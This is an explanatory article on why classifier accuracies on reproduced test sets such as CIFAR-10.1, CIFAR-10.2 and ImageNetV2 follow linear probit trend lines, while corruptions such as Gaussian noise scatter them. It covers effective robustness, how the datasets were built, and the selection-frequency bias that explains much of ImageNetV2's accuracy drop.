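# Linear accuracy trends on reproduced test sets such as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2: where they hold, where they break and why

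## Reproduced test sets, synthetic corruptions and the accuracy trend line

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of pictures in a test set that it classifies correctly. The usual test set comes from the same source as the training pictures, and accuracy on it is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Accuracy on a shifted test set, which differs in some way from the training data, is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy and is usually lower. When researchers plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many classifiers, the points often fall close to a straight line, called the trend line. "Accuracy on the line" means that the points fit this line closely.

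For classifiers trained only on the original training set, the line fits closely when the shifted test consists of fresh images collected by the original recipe, and it can fit poorly when the images are digitally damaged. This is nearly the reverse of what is sometimes claimed. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) fitted such lines for many kinds of shift and reported R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 0.996 across 219 models on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set. On CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise added, it was 0.44.

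### Two ways to build a shifted test

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has the other 10,000.

ImageNet is much larger. The 2012 edition of the competition built on it had 1,431,167 annotated images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and crowd workers sorted them into 1,000 categories.

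Researchers build a reproduced test set by repeating, as closely as they can, the process that made an existing one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made the two best-known examples, CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 images) and ImageNetV2 (10,000 images), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). All of the images are new to the classifiers. The process includes human judgement, which is hard to repeat exactly. For ImageNetV2, the important quantity is selection frequency, the share of human annotators who pick an image as showing its labelled class.

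A synthetic corruption is a defined change, such as noise, blur or fog, that a computer applies to existing test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) standardised the practice with ImageNet-C. It has 15 corruption types from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), each at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the same validation images. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. The original labels still apply, so the images don't need to be relabelled. The most important corruption below is isotropic Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount, of the same typical size, to every pixel value.

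An experimenter who corrupts images knows exactly what changed, though the result may look like little in the original data (Recht and colleagues remark that ImageNet contains few pictures of falling snow). The new pictures in a reproduced test set look much like the old ones, and the cause of any drop in accuracy is hard to find. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) draws this distinction more generally, calling a shift synthetic if it modifies existing images to test robustness and natural if it relies on unmodified ones. Natural shifts therefore include reproductions, as well as photographs from a different hospital or wildlife camera.

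### How a trend plot is made

Miller and colleagues train many models on the same training distribution, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the random seed and the optimisation method. They test each model on the original test set and the shifted one, then plot it as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A model that is equally accurate on both test sets lies on the diagonal.

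Before fitting a line, they stretch both axes with the probit scale. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below z. The probit of an accuracy is the inverse, Φ⁻¹(accuracy). An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 97.7% becomes 2. The step from 50% to 55% is worth 0.13 on this scale and the step from 90% to 95% is worth 0.36, so gains near the ceiling count for more. There is also a mathematical reason for the stretch. Accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, so a straight line in raw accuracy can hold only over a limited stretch, whereas probits run from minus to plus infinity. The trend line is then

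Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

with a slope a and an offset b that depend on the shift. The gain from the scaling is real but modest on reproductions: on ImageNetV2 and on CIFAR-10.2, a further remake of CIFAR-10, the R² is 0.98 with raw accuracies and rounds to 1.0 with probits.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted a line for CIFAR-10.1 with a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216. A wide residual network tested by Recht and colleagues scores 95.9% on the original test, or 1.74 in probits. The line predicts 0.842 × 1.74 − 0.216 = 1.25 in probits for CIFAR-10.1, which is an accuracy of Φ(1.25) = 89.4%. The measured accuracy was 89.7%.

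R² measures how well the line fits across all the models. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line predicts no better than assigning every model the average accuracy. R² depends on the choice of models as well as on the shift. A collection that runs from very weak to very strong classifiers will show a higher R² than a group with similar accuracies and the same scatter around the line, so small differences between collections mean little, but a difference as large as that between 0.99 and 0.44 does matter.

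For a single model, the useful quantity is its distance from the line. Taori and colleagues introduce it with two imaginary classifiers. Classifier A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one; classifier B scores 90% and 76%. B is ahead on the shifted test, yet it lost 14 points where A lost five, and its small lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general. To separate the two effects they define effective robustness as

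ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where f is the model and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend line gives for a model with ID accuracy x. They fit β only to models without any special robustness training. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is. The wide residual network above has about 0.3 points, which is well within the sampling error of a 2,000-image test. Research on language models has adopted a similar correction: *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the part of each OOD score that in-domain performance accounts for, and only then asks whether success on one shifted test goes with success on another.

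A model with a high ρ is not necessarily useful. Miller and colleagues point out that mixing a good classifier with random guessing can produce a model above the line. Suppose we use the same network's answer half of the time and a random pick among the ten classes the other half. Expected accuracy falls to about 53% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-10.1. The line gives only 44% for a model with 53% ID accuracy, so the mixture has an effective robustness of roughly six points. For that reason, Taori and colleagues also require a robustness method to raise OOD accuracy above that of the same model without the method.

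### What "the trend breaks" can mean

People use the phrase for three different findings, and much of the confusion about reproductions comes from mixing them up.

Every model can do worse on a new test set without breaking the linear trend. On the reproductions by Recht and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet, so the line lies below the diagonal in both cases. This is a serious failure of the classifiers, but the line's slope and offset can still be used to forecast how far a new model's accuracy will fall.

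When R² is low, the linear trend fails, and ID accuracy no longer predicts accuracy on the shifted test set well. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that models with 92–95% ID accuracy can score anywhere between 10% and 50% on shifts such as Gaussian noise.

The trend also fails when one group of models falls off the line that fits the rest. Miller and colleagues saw this when they tested ImageNet-trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images without training them on CIFAR-10. These models formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal. R² is a poor way to detect this kind of failure, because a line based on a thousand ordinary models can fit them almost perfectly and still be wrong for an unusual model that somebody wants to deploy.

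### Tight lines on reproductions, scatter under Gaussian noise

Miller and colleagues covered enough shifts to compare reproduced test sets with synthetic corruptions directly. The table gives some of their fits, all on the probit scale.

| Shifted test set | Kind of shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | Reproduction | 0.997 |
| ImageNetV2 | Reproduction | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Reproduction | 0.995 |
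| CINIC-10 (ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes) | Natural, different source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | Synthetic corruption | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images from later years, scored on the worst region) | Natural, time and place | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | Synthetic corruption | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 with isotropic Gaussian noise | Synthetic corruption | 0.44 |
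| Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue slides from a new hospital) | Natural, different source | 0.40 |

The three reproduced test sets are at the top of the list. Their trend lines also include a wide variety of models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks. On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's settings, training time or training set size moved it along the line but not off it.

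Other groups found the same linear trend on ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues obtained an r² that rounds to 1.00 from 78 standard models, and Baek and colleagues obtained 0.997 from about 50 pretrained models. They also report 0.999 for CIFAR-10.1, but the models for that figure came from the collection of Miller and colleagues, so it is more a recalculation than a second experiment.

The common claim is therefore wrong for ordinary models. It would also be wrong to say that lines hold on natural shifts and break on synthetic ones. Eight of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, including fog, snow, frost and defocus blur, gave clean lines with an R² of about 0.94 or higher, and many corruptions gave straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The loosest fit in the table is for a natural shift, the tissue slides. How a shift changes the statistical structure of the images matters more than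 whether a computer made it, and Gaussian noise changes that structure in a way that makes the accuracies of otherwise similar models differ.

The mistaken version may have come from a sound result. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts transferred little, if at all, to natural ones. A model that does better than expected on blurred or noisy images usually does not do so on ImageNetV2. This does not imply any scatter on ImageNetV2, because a model whose special training brings no benefit there will fall on the same line as the others.

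Miller and colleagues conjecture that a probit line gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2 to within one percentage point for models trained in the standard way on the original training data alone. They present their experiments as evidence for this, not proof.

### Forecasting from the line

A hospital that buys a classifier trained elsewhere, or a company that sends a self-driving car to a new city, would like to know beforehand how accurate the model will be there. Measuring this takes labelled examples from the new setting, which Baek and colleagues note are often very costly to obtain, while unlabelled examples are much easier to get. Someone who knows the trend line can instead estimate the new accuracy from ID accuracy. Knowing only that a trend line exists still helps with choosing among models, because the best model on the original test should also be the best on the shifted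 one.

But finding the slope and offset requires labelled OOD data. Baek and colleagues avoid this requirement by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, which needs no labels. Other forecasting methods use a model's own outputs on the new images. None of these methods is reliable on every dataset. *ALSA* (2025), which proposes one such method and tests it on datasets including CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and corrupted images, reports that each rival method was off by more than ten points on at least one dataset.

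So forecasts for reproductions do go wrong, in particular circumstances:

- Training a model to resist corruptions can raise its accuracy on corrupted images by a wide margin and leave its accuracy on ImageNetV2 where the line already put it. The error lies in forecasting one gain from the other.
- A zero-shot model, meaning a pretrained model that people use on a task without training it on that task's own data, can sit well above the line of ordinary models.
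- Label-free predictions can miss on a reproduction even though the true accuracies lie on a nearly perfect line.
- Test-time adaptation, which updates a trained model on the unlabelled test inputs it is being asked to classify, can tighten the line under Gaussian noise without making the model any better on a reproduction.
- A language model may have met the original test questions in its training text. Its score on the original test is then too high to forecast from.

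## CIFAR-10.1: a large drop along a straight line

CIFAR-10.1 began as a check for overfitting. For almost ten years, researchers had chosen among models by their scores on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so the best published scores might have been partly due to overfitting to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected a new test set by following the original procedure and tested 30 classifiers on it. Their 2019 paper added newer models.

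### Choosing the new images

CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up sample of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that its makers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Each picture's keyword is the noun used to find it, which is usually much narrower than the picture's CIFAR-10 class. Recht and colleagues found the exact copy of each CIFAR-10 image in Tiny Images and looked up its keyword. The most common keyword in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of ordinary airliners would have differed from the original. The researchers took the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and matched their proportions in the new set.

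The makers of CIFAR-10 paid students to select suitable images and then reviewed their choices. Two of CIFAR-10.1's creators took over these roles. For each keyword, the first looked at the existing CIFAR-10 images and then selected new ones from the rest of Tiny Images, following the original written instructions. This produced about 9,000 candidates. The second removed any that were unclear or broke the rules. They then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images and removed near-duplicates, both within the new set and between it and CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete, so no model could influence the selection.

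They kept the set small on purpose. Some keywords had few good pictures left, so a larger set would have needed more of the doubtful ones, which might have made the test harder by accident.

CIFAR-10.1 has two versions, and published figures use both. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, version 4 has 2,021 images, only 8% of them ships, while version 6 has 2,000 images spread evenly over the ten classes. The headline results come from version 4, and the probit line of Baek and colleagues comes from version 6.

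### The results

Recht and colleagues list 34 models in their 2019 paper. The table gives seven of them, in percent correct.

| Model | Original test | CIFAR-10.1 v4 | CIFAR-10.1 v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Wide residual network | 95.9 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
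| Random features, best variant | 85.6 | 73.1 | 73.6 |
| Random features, weakest variant | 83.3 | 67.9 | 68.7 |

The first five are neural networks, ranging from the best available in 2018 to an early design. The random-features models are much simpler. They pass the image through one layer of untrained filters, and only the final classification step learns from data.

The best model lost the least (2.9 points) and the weakest lost the most (15.4), and the order of the models hardly changed. On version 4 no model moved by more than four places out of 34. In raw percentages the points follow the line

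new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

A model that is one point better on the original test is about 1.7 points better on the new one (95% confidence interval for the slope: 1.63 to 1.76). A network trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, also fell almost exactly on this line.

The 2019 results allow a small test of the line fitted in the 2018 report, which had a slope of 1.62 and an offset of −65.5. The 2018 report had no models trained with AutoAugment, an automatic search for useful ways to distort the training images, and the 2019 results include five. The 2018 line predicts 93.9% accuracy for the best of them, which scored 95.5%, and its predictions for the other four are too low by less than a point. These are good forecasts, but all five are too low, as one would expect if the real trend gets steeper near 100% accuracy.

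### Three possible sources of the drop

To work out what had gone wrong, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one. Let D be the distribution that the original images come from, meaning the imagined endless supply of such images, and D′ the distribution behind the new ones. Writing L for the model's error rate on each,

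L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much tuning a model on the original test inflates its accuracy on that test. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. The third is the generalization gap, which here is only the random error from sampling 2,000 images.

Random sampling error cannot explain much of the accuracy drops. At 90% accuracy, a 95% confidence interval on 2,000 images extends a little over one percentage point either way, and most of the drops are several times larger.

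The slope is well above 1, and the newest models have the smallest drops. Adaptivity, the main suspected cause of the drops, should have produced the opposite pattern. If tuning on the test set had inflated the scores, the newest models should have dropped most, since they came after the most tuning attempts. Their gains on the original test would then have shrunk or vanished on the new one, giving a slope below 1.

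This argument depends partly on measuring the drop in percentage points. If we measure the relative growth in errors instead, the better models do worse. PyramidNet's error rate grew by a factor of 2.8, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the best random-features model's grew by a factor of 1.9, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The probit slope is also below 1. Stronger evidence is that accuracy on the new images kept rising with accuracy on the old ones, with almost no change in ranking. If a decade of tuning had only fitted the old test, the newer models would have had similar accuracy to each other on CIFAR-10.1.

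Recht and colleagues note that their result doesn't exclude one kind of overfitting. Tuning on the test set might have increased every model's drop by roughly the same number of points, which would shift the line down without changing its slope. They say that detecting this would probably require a new test set from exactly the same distribution, which nobody has. The best model lost only 2.9 points, so a constant gap can account for at most about three points of any model's drop, unless the new images were easier for that model than the old ones.

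One of their follow-up experiments also counts against it. They split the training set into five parts of 10,000 images and tested on each part after training on the other four plus the original test set. In this experiment, the VGG scored 93.6% on the original test set and between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out parts. Results were similar for two stronger networks. If the original test set had inflated the models' accuracy by several points, they should have scored lower on the held-out parts.

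Other explanations turned out to be too small:

- About 800 images in the original test set, or 8%, are near-duplicates of training images, and models get almost all of them right. For a model with 93% accuracy, removing them gives (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 92.4%, a loss of only 0.6 points.
- Retuning a VGG's learning rate and two other settings for the new images raised its accuracy on them from 85.3% to 85.8%.
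- Evening out the classes in version 6 helped the weaker models by a few tenths of a point and the best model not at all.

That leaves the distribution gap as the leading explanation: small differences in how people selected the images made them harder for the models.

### Forecasts far from the fitted models

The raw line was fit to models that scored between 83% and 98% on the original test, and a forecaster who applies it to a much weaker model will think that the trend has broken. For a model at 50%, the raw line predicts 1.69 × 50 − 72.7 = 11.8%, barely above guessing among ten classes, while the probit line predicts Φ(0.842 × 0 − 0.216) = 41.4%. For models below 43%, the raw line predicts negative accuracies.

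| Original accuracy | Raw line | Probit line | Local slope of the probit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −55.8% | 9.8% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 11.8% | 41.4% | 0.82 |
| 70% | 45.6% | 58.9% | 0.94 |
| 85% | 71.0% | 74.4% | 1.16 |
| 90% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 1.32 |
| 95% | 87.9% | 87.9% | 1.65 |
| 98% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 2.21 |

The last column shows why both lines look right for good models. A straight line on the probit scale becomes a curve when we convert it back to percentages. Its slope at any point is

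a · φ(a·z + b) / φ(z),

where z is the probit of the original accuracy, a and b are the slope and offset of the probit line, and φ is the height of the bell curve. At 95% accuracy z is 1.645, and the slope comes to 1.65, very close to the 1.69 of the raw fit. Most of the 34 models scored between 92% and 98%, where a straight line with that slope runs close to the curve. (The raw line belongs to version 4 and the probit line to version 6, but no model's accuracy differs between the versions by more than 0.8 points.)

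We can check the low end of the probit line without any experiment, because random guessing gets 10% on both tests. The line predicts 9.8% on CIFAR-10.1. Miller and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and even the very weak ones stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2.

The probit line also has errors. On version 6, the four random-features models score between 1.5 and 3.8 points below it, more than the one point that Miller and colleagues conjecture. This may be partly because Baek and colleagues fitted the line to neural networks. An error of four points is still small compared with the 29-point gap between a forecast of 12% and the probit line's 41%.

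### Models that are nearly tied

The line can also seem to fail when the models compared are all about equally accurate. Five of the 34 models scored between 96.9% and 97.1% on the original test set. On version 6 they scored between 91.9% and 93.1%, in a different order. R² for these five alone is about 0.1, although each lies within about 1.5 points of the probit line.

Much of this scatter is sampling noise. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.57 points for 93% accuracy on 2,000 images. Two models tested on the same images share some of that noise because they tend to fail on the same ones. If exactly one of the two is right on 6% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about 0.55 points, so a one-point gap is less than two standard errors. The original test also adds noise. Its standard error at 97%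 accuracy is 0.17 points, about as large as the differences between these five models. Reducing the standard error on the new test to 0.1 points would take about 65,000 images, more than CIFAR-10 contains.

The same caution applies to claims that a particular technique makes models more robust. Cutout is a training method that blanks out a random square of each image. Recht and colleagues reported in 2018 that adding it to a Shake-Shake network raised accuracy by 0.12 points on the original test and by about 1.5 points on the new one. The probit line has a slope of about 1.9 near 97%, so it would have predicted a gain of 0.2 points on the new test. The rest could be a real benefit of Cutout, but the gain shrinks to 1.2 points on version 6, and a second comparison gives little evidence of such a benefit. Adding Cutout to a wide residual network raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.0% on the original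 test and from 90.1% to 92.1% on version 6, which matches the two-point gain that the line predicts.

CIFAR-10.1 is good for forecasting roughly how accurate a model will be and for telling a 93% model from a 97% one, but it is too small to rank models within a few tenths of a point of each other.

### Harder images or different ones

The distribution gap could arise in two ways. The new images might be harder, so that any classifier would do worse on them, whatever its training data. Or they might be different but no harder, in which case models do worse because they learned patterns specific to the original data.

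CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 certainly differ in some way, though the difference is hard to detect. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell the two test sets apart, and the best was right only 53.1% of the time, no better than chance within the margin of error. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) tried more sensitive two-sample tests, which check whether two batches of data could plausibly have come from the same source. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest test detected a difference in 74% of trials. A test of the kind that Recht and colleagues had in effect used detected it in 45%, so their null result probably reflects a weak test. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) confirmed a clear shift with another method and found it much larger than the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images.

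None of these tests shows whether the difference makes the images harder. To investigate this, Recht and colleagues had nine graduate students label the images that the most models had got wrong, roughly 5% of each set (500 from the original test set and 115 from the new one). The images appeared in random order, and the students didn't know which set each came from. Four students did better on the original images and five on the new ones, and on average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones. Recht and colleagues had also looked through the images that every model got wrong and found them correctly labelled and recognisable.

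This suggests that the new images are harder for the models but not for people, though the paper rightly calls the study preliminary. With 115 images, one student's score is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. The students also never saw most of the mistakes that need explaining, since a VGG gets about 15% of the new images wrong and the 115 images are less than 6% of the set.

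If the new images are only different, not harder, training on some of them should help. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to a VGG's training data, and its accuracy on the rest barely rose, from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. This favours the explanation that the new images are harder, although 1,000 images among 51,000 may be too few to teach a network anything new.

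Lu, Nott and colleagues built CIFAR-10.2 to study this question in *Harder or Different?* (2020). The dataset also comes from Tiny Images, and its GitHub page, modestyachts' *CIFAR 10.2*, lists 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Miller and colleagues report that their own results agree with this earlier work, and they conclude that both explanations are partly right. The ImageNet-trained models, whose separate line lies closer to the diagonal, were never trained on CIFAR-10, so training gives them no advantage on its original images. Their smaller drop in accuracy suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the original data. But their accuracy still drops, so the new images must also be harder for current methods.

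One way to understand "harder" is to treat each test set as a mix of easy and hard images, an idea that Recht and colleagues raised in 2018. In the simplest version, all models get the easy images right and differ only on the hard ones. Their accuracies on the two test sets then fall on a straight line, whose slope is the new set's share of hard images divided by the original's. A slope of 1.69 would mean that the share is 69% larger in CIFAR-10.1. This version is too simple, because a perfect model would score 100% on both tests, while the fitted line predicts only 96.3% on the new one. It still shows how a larger share of hard images could produce both a tight line and a large drop.

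Wrong labels may also explain part of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.2, because a correct prediction is scored as an error when the label is wrong. *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for examining what individual neurons respond to, found that a network's neurons react to nearly the same features in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, even though accuracy is about ten points lower on CIFAR-10.2. It also found many more mislabelled and difficult images among those the network confused in CIFAR-10.2. The paper relies on inspecting examples, though, and doesn't give the number of wrong labels.

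The two remakes also have different trend lines. For CIFAR-10.2, Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.768 and an offset of −0.287, with an R² of 0.999, as close a fit as for CIFAR-10.1. By these lines, a model with 93% accuracy on the original test should score 84.8% on CIFAR-10.1 and 80.1% on CIFAR-10.2. Using the CIFAR-10.1 line to forecast that model's accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 would overestimate it by almost five points, even though both sets came from the same collection of images.

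## ImageNetV2: how annotator noise moved the line

ImageNetV2 repeats the CIFAR-10.1 experiment on a larger scale, with crowd workers instead of two graduate students. Models again scored lower on the new test set, and their scores again followed a linear trend when plotted against their original accuracy. This time, other researchers found a likely cause for most of the drop. Recht and colleagues tried to make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones, but they measured this with noisy human judgments, and the new images came out harder than intended.

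### Three test sets from one pool

The candidate images came from Flickr, as many of the originals had, and from a similar upload period. Because many search results have little to do with the search term, Recht and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. The workers saw grids of 48 images for one class at a time, with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia. They had to select every photograph that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or surrounded by other things, and leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers saw each grid, and an image's selection frequency is the share of them who selected it.

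Each grid also included a few images from the original validation set, which ImageNet papers use as the test set, so the same workers rated both original and new images. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

From this pool, the researchers built three test sets of 10,000 images, with ten images per class, and removed wrong images by hand:

- MatchedFrequency copies the selection frequencies of the original images. If three in ten of the original images of a class had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then three of the ten new ones came from that range too.
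- Threshold0.7 samples from the images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
- TopImages takes the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class.

The table shows how average accuracy changed from the original validation set, in percentage points. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's best guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its five best guesses.

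| Version | Average selection frequency | Top-1 change | Top-5 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 73% | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 85% | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 93% | +2.1 | +1.8 |

All three sets come from the same pool, and their images passed the same manual check. Yet average top-1 accuracy is about 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

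All three sets still give a good linear fit. Changing the selection rule moved the line up or down without scattering the models around it, so a forecaster needs the line for the right version. For MatchedFrequency, the raw line is

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

A ResNet-152, a standard deep network, scores 78.3% on the original set. The line predicts 66.7% for it on MatchedFrequency, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. The average model scored two points higher on TopImages than on the original set, so the same line would underestimate accuracy there by about 14 points.

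"ImageNetV2" on its own usually means MatchedFrequency, the only version designed to replicate the original. According to the workers' ratings, its images were slightly easier to recognise than the originals (73% against 71%), yet every model did worse on them.

### Why matching made the images harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it, and asking ten workers gives only a rough estimate. For example, if the true frequency is 60%, there is a 17% chance that eight or more of the ten will select the image.

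They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, while those in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match pile A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will pass. In the recorded flips, these coins look identical to the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time when flipped again. The first ten flips cannot reveal the mistake because they were used to choose the coins.

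Similarly, ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality check when its makers built the dataset, so their true selection frequencies tend to be high. The Flickr candidates had not been checked, and many were poor examples of their class. If an ImageNet image and a candidate both have an observed frequency of 75%, the candidate's is more likely to be inflated by chance. Its true frequency is therefore probably lower, but matching treats the two images as equivalent.

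A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let s be the true selection frequency, and let p_Flickr(s) and p₁(s) be its distributions among the Flickr candidates and the original images. Engstrom and colleagues assume that these are beta distributions, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1: Beta(α, β) for Flickr and Beta(α + 1, β) for ImageNet, which leans towards higher values. If n workers rate each image, the matched set has the distribution

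n / (n + α + β) · p₁(s) + (α + β) / (n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s).

The matched set is therefore a mixture of the intended ImageNet distribution and the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With ten workers and α = β = 2, the Flickr part is 4/14, or about 29%. The average true frequency in this example is 60% for ImageNet and 50% for Flickr, so the matched set averages 57.1%. Its observed average is still 60%, which is why the mismatch doesn't appear in the original ratings.

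With 40 workers, the Flickr part would shrink to 9%, but no finite number of workers would eliminate it. Engstrom and colleagues chose these distributions for illustration, so the 29% is not an estimate for the real ImageNetV2.

### Measuring the bias

New ratings can reveal this bias. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the original validation set, using mixed grids that didn't show which set an image came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were 4.5 points behind, whereas they had been two points ahead in the earlier ratings.

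Both averages are well above the earlier 71% and 73%, probably because the new study screened its workers, paid them more and used grids with a larger share of good images. To check that these changes had not created the gap, Engstrom and colleagues also went back to the original ratings:

- When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. Noisier ratings produced a harder test set, as their explanation predicts.
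- They matched images using five workers' ratings and checked the result with the remaining workers. The chosen images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the ratings used for matching, but 69% in the others.
- They used a separate group of ratings to remove poor candidates before matching. The resulting set had almost the same observed selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but accuracy on it was about three points higher. If matching worked perfectly, the starting pool would not have mattered.

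These checks show that the bias was present in the original procedure, but ten ratings per image are too few to measure exactly how much it lowered accuracy. The estimate of that drop comes from the new ratings.

To make that estimate, Engstrom and colleagues asked how accurate a model would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. This adjusted accuracy is

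∫ P(correct | s) · p₁(s) ds,

where P(correct | s) is the model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with true frequency s. Nobody can observe s directly, so they estimated the result in three ways.

| Method | Remaining accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the 40-worker ratings | 5.7 points |
| Reweighting with a jackknife correction | 4.6 points |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

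The first correction gives more weight to images whose observed selection frequency is more common in ImageNet. It corrects too little because even 40 ratings contain some noise. The jackknife recalculates the result leaving out one worker at a time, uses the changes to estimate the remaining bias, and subtracts it. The last method fits smooth curves to the true selection frequencies and to the model's accuracy at each frequency, while allowing for noise in the ratings.

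By this last estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The exact figure depends on the curves chosen, but even the simplest correction, which doesn't use them, removes about half of the gap.

The way the images were selected could also explain part of the remaining 3.6 points. The analysis ignores that some workers select images more readily than others. The original images passed two checks, one when ImageNet's makers collected them and another in the new study, whereas the new images only had to satisfy recent workers. If people's idea of a class changed in between, the original images would have an advantage that the new ratings don't capture.

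### The corrected line

After the correction, the models' accuracies still fall on a straight line, but its slope drops from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. With the old slope, a model 20 points ahead of another on ImageNet would be 22.6 points ahead on ImageNetV2, and with the new slope it would be 20.2 points ahead. Strong and weak models therefore lose about the same amount of accuracy.

A slope of 1 weakens the argument against overfitting that Recht and colleagues based on slopes above 1. It still means that progress on ImageNet carries over in full, but it is also consistent with overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, which they could not rule out. The adaptivity gap and the distribution gap, two of the three gaps in their decomposition, could both contribute to the remaining 3.6 points, and Engstrom and colleagues cannot separate them.

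The uncorrected line still predicts a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2, because the images have not changed. The correction matters for explaining why accuracy fell and for building another test set. A team that repeated the procedure exactly, except with five workers per image, should expect a line about two points lower.

### Human accuracy on the two sets

The four researchers who made ImageNetV2 do not seem to have published a direct reply, but they all worked on *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020). That paper examines the accuracy drop by testing whether the new images are harder for people, and does not discuss the bias in the matching.

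Five of the authors trained themselves to recognise all 1,000 classes by practising on other ImageNet images and writing a 400-page guide to the differences between similar classes. They then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in random order, with 100 training images per class for reference. They spent less than 26 seconds on each of half the images, but much longer on a few.

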